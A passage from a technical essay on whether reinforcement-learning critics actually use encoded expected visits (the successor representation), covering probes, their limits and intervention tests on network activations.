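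In general, the remaining error lines up with the main eigenvector of P, a vector that P only rescales. The proof assumes that P has distinct, real eigenvalues, which rules out the three-state chain. An eigenvector of P is also an eigenvector of M, so a bootstrapped critic's values do contain some information about expected visits before they converge. In a tabular critic, though, this information is only the leftover from initialisation that the extra column b tracked earlier, and it disappears as training converges.

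Features in a network could keep the information for longer, but Lyle and Rowland found that this isn't guaranteed when a network learns its features and output weights together. If rewards are rare, the output weights may shrink towards zero, and then the features stop changing. Adding outputs that predict the totals of many randomly chosen reward functions, each with fixed output weights, can prevent this. As the number of these extra outputs goes to infinity, the features converge to MZ, where Z is a random matrix. Each feature is then a random mixture of the columns of M, so the network's features are made of expected visits.

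When the output weights can also change, the theory no longer describes what happens. In a small four-room grid world, one feature first came to resemble a smooth eigenvector of P and later a jagged one. Lyle and Rowland also trained agents with random extra predictions on Atari games, but they measured the scores, not whether the features encoded expected visits.

### Why decoding isn't enough

The usual way to find out what a network's activations contain is to train a probe, a small and often linear model that predicts some quantity from them. Here the probe would predict the row of M for a given state. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the limitation of probes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*: "A probe reports that information is decodable, not that the model uses it." Their paper, from the company Guide Labs, is about language models, but the point applies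 equally to critics.

The two linear critics for the chain show that a probe can decode M from a critic that doesn't use it. A linear probe recovers every row of M perfectly from both critics, but only the critic that receives M as input computes its value from expected visits. For that critic, the probe copies the input. The other critic receives a state marker, which the probe multiplies by a copy of M learned from the investigator's own training data.

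Some controls make probes more informative. The investigator can train the probe on some states and test it on others, so that it can't succeed by memorising a row for each state. A second probe, trained on a shuffled map in which every state has some other state's row, shows how much of the accuracy comes from identifying the state. These controls can show that the activations vary with expected visits across unfamiliar states, but they don't show that the later layers use this information.

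### Altering the encoded visits

To show that the critic uses the expected visits it encodes, the investigator has to change them and check whether its value changes as the decomposition predicts. Suppose a probe reads 0.81 expected visits to the goal from the activations in the start state. The investigator alters the activations until the probe reads 0.5, keeps the probe's readings for the other states the same, and runs the remaining layers. If the critic multiplies expected visits by rewards, and the goal's reward is 1, its output should fall by 0.31.

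At a linear output layer, this test is too easy. The critic that looks up a state marker passes it. Changing its input from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, −0.31) moves the probe's reading from (1, 0.9, 0.81) to (1, 0.9, 0.5), and the output becomes 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5, exactly as predicted. The reason is general. Let h be the activations, D the probe and w the output weights. If the probe's reading multiplied by the rewards reproduces the critic's value, then

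$$w\cdot h = r\cdot Dh$$

for every h in the data, and therefore for every weighted sum of them. Any alteration built from activations that the network produces will change the two sides equally. The investigator would be running the reconstruction test again in a more complicated way. The alteration has to come earlier in the network, with non-linear layers after it, so that the size of the effect isn't fixed in advance.

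Environments with a single reward are also too easy, because expected visits to the goal and value are then the same quantity up to a constant factor. The network that counts the steps to the goal, n, and outputs 0.9 to the power n would pass. A probe could read the expected visits from n, and raising n from 2 to about 6.6 would lower both the probe's reading and the network's output to 0.5.

A better environment would have several rewards of different sizes, such as a coin worth 1, a jewel worth 3 and a pit worth −2. Raising the encoded visits to one of these by 0.1 should change the value by 0.1 for the coin, 0.3 for the jewel and −0.2 for the pit. Raising the encoded visits to the coin by 0.3 while lowering those to the jewel by 0.1 should leave the value unchanged. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a network that carries only a running total. The investigator would also make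 random alterations of the same size for comparison.

Large artificial changes can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use, where its output may not mean much. One way to avoid this is to use activations recorded in another situation. Suppose the agent can see whether a door is open, and has trained with it both open and locked. The investigator records the activations in the same square under both conditions, then copies only the part that encodes expected visits from the locked case into the open one. If the critic uses that part, its output should move to the value that a locked door implies. The investigator would also need to check that other probes still read the door as open. If they don't, the copy might have carried over the fact that the door is locked, and later layers could have looked up a value from that.

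A partial effect would be harder to interpret. If the value moves by half the predicted amount, the investigator may have missed a second copy of the information in the network, or the network may combine expected visits with something else. The predicted change for unrewarded states is zero, but the value would also stay the same if the network ignored those states. They therefore need the revaluation test, which places a new reward on them.

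A clear pass would be good evidence that the decomposition reflects the critic's computation in the situations tested. The investigator would still need rollouts to check that the encoded visits are correct.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this test on a trained critic. Critics built to use their predictions, such as those with embedded self-prediction, would pass it at the layer where the predictions enter, but only because their designers put them there. The nearest work on other kinds of model has the same limitation. Madsen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter language model with a layer of named concepts just before its output. Anyone can amplify or suppress a concept, and the concepts' contributions add up exactly. They do so because the design is additive, as in a linear critic, which doesn't show that the concepts are labelled correctly. Beechey and colleagues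 analyse the predictions of reinforcement learning agents by working out how much each observed feature contributes. Their method could show that a value depends on the door being open, but not whether the network uses the door's state to predict expected visits and then computes the value from them.

A small agent would be enough for this experiment. In a grid world with a few hundred squares, an investigator can calculate the exact expected visits, M = (I − γP)⁻¹, and so know what the probe should read. The investigator could also train two critics with the same non-linear layers, one on M and the other on state markers. Testing both would show what results to expect from a critic that receives expected visits and from one that has to compute them or do without, before anyone tries the test on a critic whose workings are unknown.
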